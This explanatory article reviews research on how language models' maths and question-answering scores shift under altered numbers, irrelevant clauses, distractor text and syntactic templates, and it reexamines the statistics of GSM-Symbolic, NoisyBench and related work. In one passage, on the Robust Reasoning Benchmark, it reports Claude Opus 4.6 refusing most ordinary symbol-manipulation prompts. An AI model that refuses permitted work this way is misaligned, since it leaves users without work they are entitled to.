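When a maths problem asks for a number, a model can't use the multiple-choice shortcuts that rely on comparing answer options. But the problem and its solution may have been in the model's training data. The model may also have learned shortcuts that work on ordinary problems, such as using every number in the text.

GSM8K is a 2021 collection of over 8,000 school word problems that need only a few steps of basic arithmetic. By 2024, the strongest models solved about 95% of its test questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple then reported in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) that small changes to the questions lowered the scores of nearly every model they tried. They concluded that the language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data.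 This conclusion became widely known, but later work has undercut much of the evidence for it.

### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

The researchers turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 tests, each containing one version of all 100 questions. They then ran 25 models on these tests, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

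Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score. Changing only the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it most. The models would show this pattern if they had memorised the original problems, but also if the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

The researchers also made the problems longer. In one template, the task is to find the cost of a phone call whose price per minute drops after 10 minutes. The first extra clause adds another price drop after 25 minutes, and the second adds a discount on large bills.

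| Model | Originals | Variants | One more clause | Two more clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The last two columns are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the extra clauses change the answer and make the problem harder for anyone. The small models did badly on the longer problems, while the score of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, barely changed.

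### How much of this is chance?

If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or about 3.6 percentage points. If the measured score is 85%, the 95% Wilson interval is 77% to 91%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues highlighted the gap between a model's best and worst scores on the 50 tests, which was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But with a standard error of 3.6 points, the highest and lowest of 50 scores would typically be about 16 points apart by chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in detail in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, and added that chance variation grows as accuracy falls from near 100% towards 50%, so the wider spread on longer problems needs no special explanation.

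Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models did worse on the variants than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 variant scores, and nearly every drop they tested was statistically significant. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for error in both the original and variant scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Their test didn't account for each variant having a matching original, which made it less sensitive than it could have been.

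In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, a solver that understands a question should get every renamed copy right, and one that doesn't should get every copy wrong, so chance should have little effect on the results. Gemma2-9B got some copies right and others wrong. This is good evidence that the model was unreliable, but not that it was matching patterns, because people who understand a problem also make slips, though perhaps fewer.

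The new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The only template printed in full in the paper, about a child's toys, allows only totals above 100, whereas the original question has a total of 62. From separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

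Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% of its calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution takes four calculations, this difference would explain about two points of the model's eight-point drop. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the drop for some models.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

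In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the models using a method that accounts for the templates.

Five thousand variants of 100 questions provide less information than 5,000 independent questions, because a model's answers to variants of the same question tend to be correlated. In the rerun, Gemma2-27B got either all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong for 56 templates. For those templates, the other 50 versions add no information once one result is known. If every template behaved like this, the standard error at 85% accuracy would be 3.6 points. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would give 0.5 points, making small differences in accuracy look far more certain than they are.

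A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each template its own level of difficulty. In outline, for each language model:

log-odds of a right answer = overall level + template's own level + effect of being a variant

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The second term, the "random intercept", allows templates to differ in difficulty and treats their levels as draws from a bell curve. The third term is the same for all templates, so it measures whether variants are harder than originals after adjusting for the template's difficulty. For Gemma2-9B, the template levels had a standard deviation of 3.2. If the model had a 50% chance on an average template, it would have about a 96% chance on one that was one standard deviation easier and about a 4% chance on one that was one standard deviation harder. To estimate the uncertainty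 in the variant effect, the researchers refitted the equation on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates.

Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would show a significant drop by chance even if performance had not really changed. After a correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% on the original problems to 39.7% on the variants, remained significant.

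The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 original questions, a drop of that size can easily fail to reach significance, as one Mistral model's 6.7-point drop did. The 20 results are not independent, since the models come from a few families and all answered the same questions, but such a consistent direction suggests that the variants were somewhat harder for these models.

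The variant effect is partly due to the larger numbers in the variants. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts their digits. The total for the toy problem is 5.1 in its original form (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 7.4 in one variant (71, 47, 30 and 238). When they added this measure to the equation, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

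They also reran the eight models with different worked examples in the prompt. Two versions reworded the solutions, one of them under headings such as "Given" and "To find". In two others, the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original problems to the variants, in percentage points.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Reworded, with headings | Program | Program, with headings |
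|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |

Phi-2, the model with by far the largest drop, solved 66.6% of the variants when it only had to write a program. So it could usually work out what to calculate but made errors when it did the calculations itself. Memorised answers may still have helped it solve the original problems when it answered in ordinary prose.

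Długosz and colleagues concluded that only two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. Both had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers didn't explain it. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the first rewording only reduced Gemma2-9B's drop from 7.9 to 5.5 points. That made the drop non-significant but doesn't show that it had disappeared.

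The rerun also casts doubt on some of the 2024 figures. The original paper reports that Gemma-7B fell from 50% on the original problems to 25.6% on the variants, the largest drop of any model. It gives the same variant score and spread for a second version of Gemma-7B that had scored only 33% on the originals. This duplication looks like a copying error. In the rerun, Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. The same kind of duplication affects Llama3-8B, the only model that had seemed to do significantly better on the variants, and in the rerun it did worse on them.

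All 20 models in the re-evaluation are open and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show how GPT-4o, o1-preview or today's models would perform. The re-evaluation also left out the problems with irrelevant facts, where the original effects were much larger.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues created the GSM-NoOp problems by adding statements that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

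| Model | Variants | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Phi-3-mini's score was over 65 percentage points lower than its score on the full GSM8K test, which is where the paper's "up to 65%" comes from. Chance can't explain drops like these. Ivanova and colleagues found little in the other results, but they confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse with the irrelevant facts.

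The likely shortcut is to turn every number or familiar phrase into an operation. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models often treated "discount" as a cue to multiply, whatever the context. They suspect that training problems rarely contain irrelevant facts. If so, the shortcut gives the right answer on nearly every ordinary problem, and a model could score 95% on GSM8K without having to decide whether a fact matters.

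Worked examples in the prompt didn't fix the problem. In one attempt, the researchers showed models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant fact. The models only had to follow the same steps with new numbers, but the main models' scores barely changed. Some weaker models improved a lot. In the other attempt, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp questions, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant fact. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

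Mirzadeh and colleagues take these failures as a sign of a deeper flaw in reasoning, and claim that models copy solution steps. But as Ivanova and colleagues point out, the first failure is hard to reconcile with that claim, because a model that was good at copying steps would have got those questions right.

### Were the added facts really irrelevant?

Some of the added facts are easier to dismiss than others. In another published example, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong on a strict reading, but a reader might well wonder why the donation is in the question.

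*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether such ambiguity explains the drops. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write an irrelevant statement for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. When all 945 were included, scores fell by about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged which statements were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a statement that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later period, but removed one saying that a player's three-point baskets were "later reviewed" and counted as two-pointers.

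On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because this was the version current in 2024, which had lost about 32 points in Apple's test. The difference must therefore come from the questions and not from better models.

According to the study, the models simply treated the extra facts as if they were there for a purpose, which was reasonable. That probably accounts for much of the drop, but the filter may have removed more than ambiguous statements. A language model decided which statements were irrelevant, and it may have rejected exactly the ones that mislead language models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the statements, while a second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36%. The two often disagreed, but the drops were also close to zero on the questions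 that Claude kept. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a true loss of a few points. Scores from people on the same questions would help, since a person who reads the kiwi problem carefully should still get 190.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked inside a model for the mistake. They rebuilt GSM-NoOp with human checks and studied Llama-3.3-70B, which processes a problem in 80 successive layers. They distinguish four stages, in which the model drops story details such as names, selects the operations to perform, fills in the numbers and calculates the result.

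To find where the model plans its solution, the researchers paired problems that differed by one necessary step and gave both the same worked solution, which was complete only for the shorter problem. They then copied the model's internal activity at the end of the solution from the shorter problem into the longer one. On a scale where 1 means the model became as ready to stop and answer as it was on the shorter problem, copying at layer 30 had an effect of 0.08 and copying at layer 36 had an effect of 0.88. The plan therefore seems to form between those layers.

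Irrelevant facts disrupt this planning stage. Qu and Gomes traced the failures to a small set of attention heads, the components of a transformer that relate tokens to one another. Some of these heads push the model towards the wrong plan, and others push against it. A single adjustment to the heads' strength, with no further training, corrected about half of the failures. On this account, a model that answers 185 has put "subtract 5" into its plan and then carried out the plan correctly. That is a real error, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that the model doesn't reason at all, because the rest of the procedure is intact.

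### Newer models and harder mathematics

Tests of other models suggest that irrelevant facts still cause mistakes, though how many depends on the model and on how strongly the fact suggests a calculation. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) added harmless details to GSM8K questions, such as that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast. GPT-4o's score did not fall, o1-preview got two fewer of the 56 questions right, and a small Llama model got eleven fewer. These details rarely suggest a calculation. The models did much worse when the researchers filled most of the prompt with unrelated documents.

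Added numbers reduced accuracy more in two studies of problems in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 became less accurate as the number of irrelevant facts rose, though the test had only 60 problems. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points, while ordinary models lost up to 41. Facts about a related person or thing reduced accuracy the most. The language can't explain these losses by itself, since the problems without the extra facts were also in Bangla.

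More recent models have done better on related tests. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted unnecessary steps into the reasoning instead of irrelevant facts into the question, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash still scored at least 99%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways, for example by distorting the syntax. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, which is a different fault from using a shortcut.

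Models have improved at harder mathematics much faster than the 2024 paper would suggest. On IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Claude Opus 4 scored 22.3%, GPT-5 65.6% and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think 80.0%. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!".

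These results refute the broad reading of the original claim, that language models in general can only reproduce solution steps from their training data. A system with that limit could hardly solve nearly all of these difficult problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning, because training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause had not helped it solve problems with two. This one result was weak evidence of what better training could achieve.

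GPT-6 Astra's abilities have no bearing on the narrower claim that particular models in 2024 relied on patterns. That claim has to be judged by tests of those models, and the evidence from them is mixed. A high score on hard problems also does not show how a model reached each answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), human graders found that four leading models sometimes reached right answers through flawed reasoning. In one case, GPT-5 ignored the possibility that a denominator was zero.

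FrontierMath is also not designed to test whether a model will use a number just because it appears in the problem. A model can be very good at mathematics and still do this. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 problems in one category on each of five attempts, but also gave a solution to 29% of the nonsensical problems.

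## Irrelevant text in the prompt: stable averages, changed answers

The kiwi problem had one irrelevant clause inside the question. In everyday use, most irrelevant text is around the question, in web pages from a search or earlier parts of a long conversation. Researchers can imitate this by putting irrelevant text before a benchmark question and checking whether the answer changes.

A study from July 2026 added meaningless text to prompts. The researchers combined random letters into 10,000 pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and used them to make ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They took questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight language models answered each question 20 times without a context and 20 times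 with one.

Average accuracy changed little. GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, with an average change of 0.0 points, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and lost 2.1 points. But these averages combine questions on which a model improved with questions on which it got worse.

To separate the two, the researchers calculated the change for each question, Δ, which is the model's accuracy on that question with the context minus its accuracy without it. They then used two measures:

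- **Instability** is the mean of |Δ| over all questions, so gains and losses add up instead of cancelling.
- **Worst-tail Degradation** is the mean loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

In an invented test of ten questions, the context has no effect on seven of them:

| Question | Without context | With context | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | same | same | 0 |
| 8 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
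| 9 | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | +30 |

The average change is zero. Instability is (60 + 30 + 30) / 10 = 12 points, and Worst-tail Degradation is 60 points, because the worst tenth is question 8 alone.

The real results followed the same pattern. The figures below are in percentage points, after a correction for chance.

| Model | Instability, MMLU-Pro | Worst-tail Degradation, MMLU-Pro | Worst-tail Degradation, GPQA |
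|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, gains and losses of roughly two points each cancelled out.

### Correcting for chance

Both measures would be above zero even if the context did nothing. A model that gets a question right half the time might get 12 of 20 right in one condition and 8 of 20 in the other, an apparent loss of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference for such a question is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.16, or 16 points.

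Chance affects Worst-tail Degradation more, because the metric selects the questions with the largest measured losses, and those losses are partly due to chance. If every question had a 50% chance of a right answer, the worst tenth would appear to lose about 28 points through chance alone. The actual effect of chance is smaller because models get many questions right or wrong almost every time.

The researchers therefore simulated 1,000 experiments in which the context had no effect, and subtracted the resulting noise floor from the measured values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the measured loss in the worst tenth was 36.8 points and the floor was 10.6, which leaves 26.2. As a second check, they chose the worst questions with half of the samples and measured the loss on the other half, which gave 29.0 points for GPT-5.4, with a 95% interval from 20 to 38. So the losses are real, though their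 exact size is uncertain.

### Which questions change?

The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes was close to zero. Each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the two halves of its samples. The researchers estimate that, even with measurement noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

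Even for one model, which questions are affected depends on the irrelevant text in the prompt. Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to change some answers. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with its changes at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000. Real web pages, random real words and earlier questions with their answers also caused instability. The earlier questions caused the most, perhaps because they look most like the task.

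Putting nonsense before the question corrected one of GPT-5.4's answers and made another wrong. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, the model chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the nonsense and correctly chose E with it. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 after the nonsense, it added 11 and 9, got 19 and did not correct the error. Without the nonsense, it also wrote 19 at first but then corrected itself to 20, so it seems to have been close to a mistake already.

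### Distractors that resemble the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report much larger drops in average accuracy on NoisyBench, a collection of eleven existing benchmarks with irrelevant text added. They tested seven models on 2,766 examples under four conditions: no added text, random documents, random chat histories, and "hard negatives", which resemble the question but should not help to answer it. Three of the benchmarks already had hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them for the others, with instructions to match the topic, echo surface details and leave the right answer unchanged.

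The table shows some of the results for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which has since been superseded. The last row is recalculated from the scores on all eleven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No added text | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| TauBench Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
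| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Reported average | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |

The two averages differ because Lee and colleagues report a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

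harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so one such score can dominate the harmonic mean. If a model scores 50 on two tasks and then falls to 1 on one of them, its arithmetic mean drops from 50 to 25.5, but its harmonic mean drops to about 2.

This explains most of the paper's most striking figure, a fall of 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, largely because its already low TauBench Retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that benchmark, the harmonic mean would have fallen from 41.5 to 20.3, or 51%. The arithmetic mean of all eleven scores fell from about 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%, which is still a large loss. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the reported fall of 38% becomes 29%.

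Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text is enough to make a model misaligned, but the result they cite, Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, came from hard negatives. Random documents lowered the score by 4 points and random chats by 10.

Some of the hard negatives may not be irrelevant either. One BBQ item says that Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a permission slip, and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, but the model answered "Noor". According to its written reasoning, the added text told stories about the same people, and in one of them Noor accepted her husband's view. The inference is poor, but it was based on relevant details in the added text, much like the donated loaves in the maths problems.

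### Why the results differ so much

The two studies agree more closely where they test the same model on the same benchmark. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b lost 2.1 points with the invented words and 2.9 with NoisyBench's random documents. It lost 5.0 with hard negatives and 12.3 with random chats, so the loss does not depend only on how closely the added text resembles the question.

A more tightly controlled comparison suggests that resemblance itself matters. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other real documents. These were either on the same topic as the source or hard negatives borrowed from other questions, so the two kinds were similar in length. With four added documents, GPT-5-mini scored 70.7% when they were on the same topic and 74.8% when they were not, compared with 76.3% for the source alone. The gap was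 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two-document and four-document results. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no consistent difference.

These effects are far smaller than those in NoisyBench. This may be partly because Luo and colleagues used real documents, which people had checked for leaked answers, whereas a language model wrote many of NoisyBench's distractors to make the problems harder. The models and questions also differ, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

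A transformer's attention mechanism offers one explanation of why similar text does more harm. The mechanism divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in the prompt, and text that resembles the question tends to get a larger share. In outline, the share left for the passage with the answer is

share = 1 / (1 + sum of the distractors' weights relative to that passage)

Suppose there are 100 distractors, and that each unrelated one gets 0.03% as much attention as the right passage, while each similar one gets 37% as much. If all the distractors are unrelated, the right passage gets about 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with similar ones cuts its share to 21%, and replacing all of them cuts it to 3%, with most of the drop coming from the first few replacements.

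Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) derived this relationship in *The First Drop of Ink* and found a similar curve in accuracy. They kept the prompt's length constant and varied the share of passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B with 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of such passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. If every passage did equal harm, that share would have been 10%. But attention is only part of how a model produces an answer, and a model may attend to a passage to reject it.

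The two studies also score answers differently. The July study estimated how often a model gets each question right. For most of its benchmarks, NoisyBench uses pass@k, which counts a question as correct if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It sets k to 8 where the original benchmark did not specify a number. If a distractor cut a model's chance of a right answer from 90% to 30%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts would still be 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). Pass@k can therefore hide the kind of instability that the July study found. For TauBench, NoisyBench instead requires all k attempts to succeed, which lowers the scores of inconsistent models and may have contributed to the very low retail scores.

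### Instability or a shortcut?

A model that changes its answer when someone adds nonsense to the prompt has a fault, but it isn't necessarily using a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule, so we can use it to predict which items the model will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give, as with word overlap for BERT on HANS.

The changes in the July study don't look like this. The invented words have no meaning that could point to an answer, the changes went in both directions, and different models changed their answers on different questions. GPT-5.4's answers changed more on questions where it had been uncertain, but that uncertainty hardly predicted whether they would improve or get worse. The simplest explanation is that the extra text slightly disturbs the model's calculation, which changes the answer when the options were already close. Some unknown feature of the contexts could still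 explain the changes, but nobody has found a rule that predicts them.

A net loss of right answers would not show that the changes follow a rule, either. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic problems with up to 20 distractors and found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But a model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. If distractors changed one answer in ten at random, they would change about eight right answers and two wrong ones, and the score would fall.

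Errors caused by hard negatives are more likely to come from a shortcut. The model may be treating text about the right people or topic as evidence. In the BBQ example, it did move towards the answer that the added text suggested. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of each distractor, one pointing to Noor and one to Miguel, and checking whether the model's wrong answers change with the text. NoisyBench's accuracy scores can't show this because they count all wrong answers the same.

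Lee and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B attended more to distractors when it got simple arithmetic problems wrong than when it got them right. That fits a shortcut, but a model might also attend more to irrelevant text when something else causes the error.

### Does more reasoning help?

In the July study, a little reasoning removed much of the instability. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. The drop on SimpleQA Verified was smaller, from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning helps less with recalling a fact. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low also made it much more stable, but going from medium to high did not improve the worst tail further. At high effort, it made few calculation errors but still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked.

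NoisyBench seems to show the opposite. Lee and colleagues set reasoning effort to high wherever a model allowed it and still found large losses. They also generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they examined, whereas without distractors they were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others.

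These findings are compatible. The July study changed how much reasoning a model was allowed to do, while the NoisyBench analysis compared long and short answers produced under the same setting. A model may write more because it is already confused, so long answers can be less accurate even if reasoning helps overall. The distractors also differ, since nonsense gives a model nothing to reason about, but a plausible document can mislead it further at each step.

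Other tests show no consistent advantage for reasoning models. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds noise to tool-use tasks. Reasoning models were less robust than ordinary models in most of its settings, and sometimes invented explanations that made the noise seem to fit. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models a four-step deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most coped with 32 irrelevant rules. With 64, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65%, while another, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, still scored 100% with 128.

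### What training changes

Training can make a model more accurate and less stable at the same time. The July study measured this on MMLU with open models, using the probability each model gave the right option, which avoids sampling noise. With post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma 4 12B's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5% and its Worst-tail Degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by about one point and Worst-tail Degradation by almost eight. In Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published copies from each training stage, instability increased when the model learned from example answers and again when it learned from preferences between answers.

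In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion, that models answer more consistently across different versions of a prompt as their benchmark scores approach the maximum. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that gets nearly everything right in every version has few answers that can change. Gemma scored 78.5%, so many of its answers could still change.

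Training aimed at the problem may help. Lee and colleagues built a training set with distractors and compared several methods on three open models. Training on example answers usually made the models worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers worked better, and it worked slightly better still when it also rewarded the model for finding the relevant information. For this second reward, which they call RARE, the model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning, and a second model compares it with a reference.

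The reported gains need as careful a reading as the reported losses. With hard negatives, RARE raised the harmonic mean of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 6.3 to 25.6, which the paper reports as a 306% improvement. The arithmetic mean rose by 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4, and rewarding only correct answers raised it to 39.7. Another headline gain, 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, appears to come from a calculation error. The eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, not the printed 55.5, so the gain over the untrained model's 35.7 is about 25%.

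## Sentence templates that stand in for a subject area

Changing either the text around a question or the form of the question itself can change a model's answer. If the training data mostly used one kind of sentence for one topic, a model might treat that sentence structure as a sign of the topic.

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a body of text. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) automatically labeled each word with its part of speech, then searched for repeated runs of four to eight labels. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both fit the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. Of the templates in model-written text, 76% also appeared in pretraining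 data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. One open model, OLMo-7B, had learned its templates by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens.

Templates describe grammar only roughly. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) points out that "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "I liked the twist in the plot". But "with a spoon" modifies "ate", while "in the plot" modifies "twist".

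*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tests whether models use templates as a shortcut. In its main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is nonsense, but both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. A model could answer both by learning that this sequence goes with questions about countries and then giving the country that goes with "Paris". The match is loose, however, because the finer set of labels used in the paper's experiments separates "where" from "quickly" and "is" from "sit".

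### One template for each kind of fact

For a controlled test, the researchers took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database of facts based on Wikipedia. They treated each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, as a separate subject area with its own template. The template for countries produced sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the subject area by itself.

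They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such sentences, covering 17 kinds of fact. In the test, a model had to supply the second name. There were five types of prompt:

- **Exact** prompts repeat the training sentence and show how well the model learned the facts.
- **Synonym** prompts keep the template and the meaning but change the words ("Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to"). A low score would suggest that the model had memorised the wording.
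- **Antonym** prompts keep the template but are supposed to reverse the meaning ("Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with"). A high score would suggest that the model ignores the meaning.
- **Disfluent** prompts fill the template with random words ("Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under"). They test whether the template is enough without any meaning.
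- **Paraphrase** prompts keep the meaning but change the template ("One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and"). A low score would suggest that the model needs the template.

The researchers also put each pair of names into templates from other areas, for example Paris into the sentence for genres. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy with the area's own template and the second is accuracy with another area's. All three models are the versions trained to follow instructions.

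| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The base models, without instruction training, gave similar results. Across all six models, using another subject area's template lowered accuracy on exact prompts by an average of 51 points.

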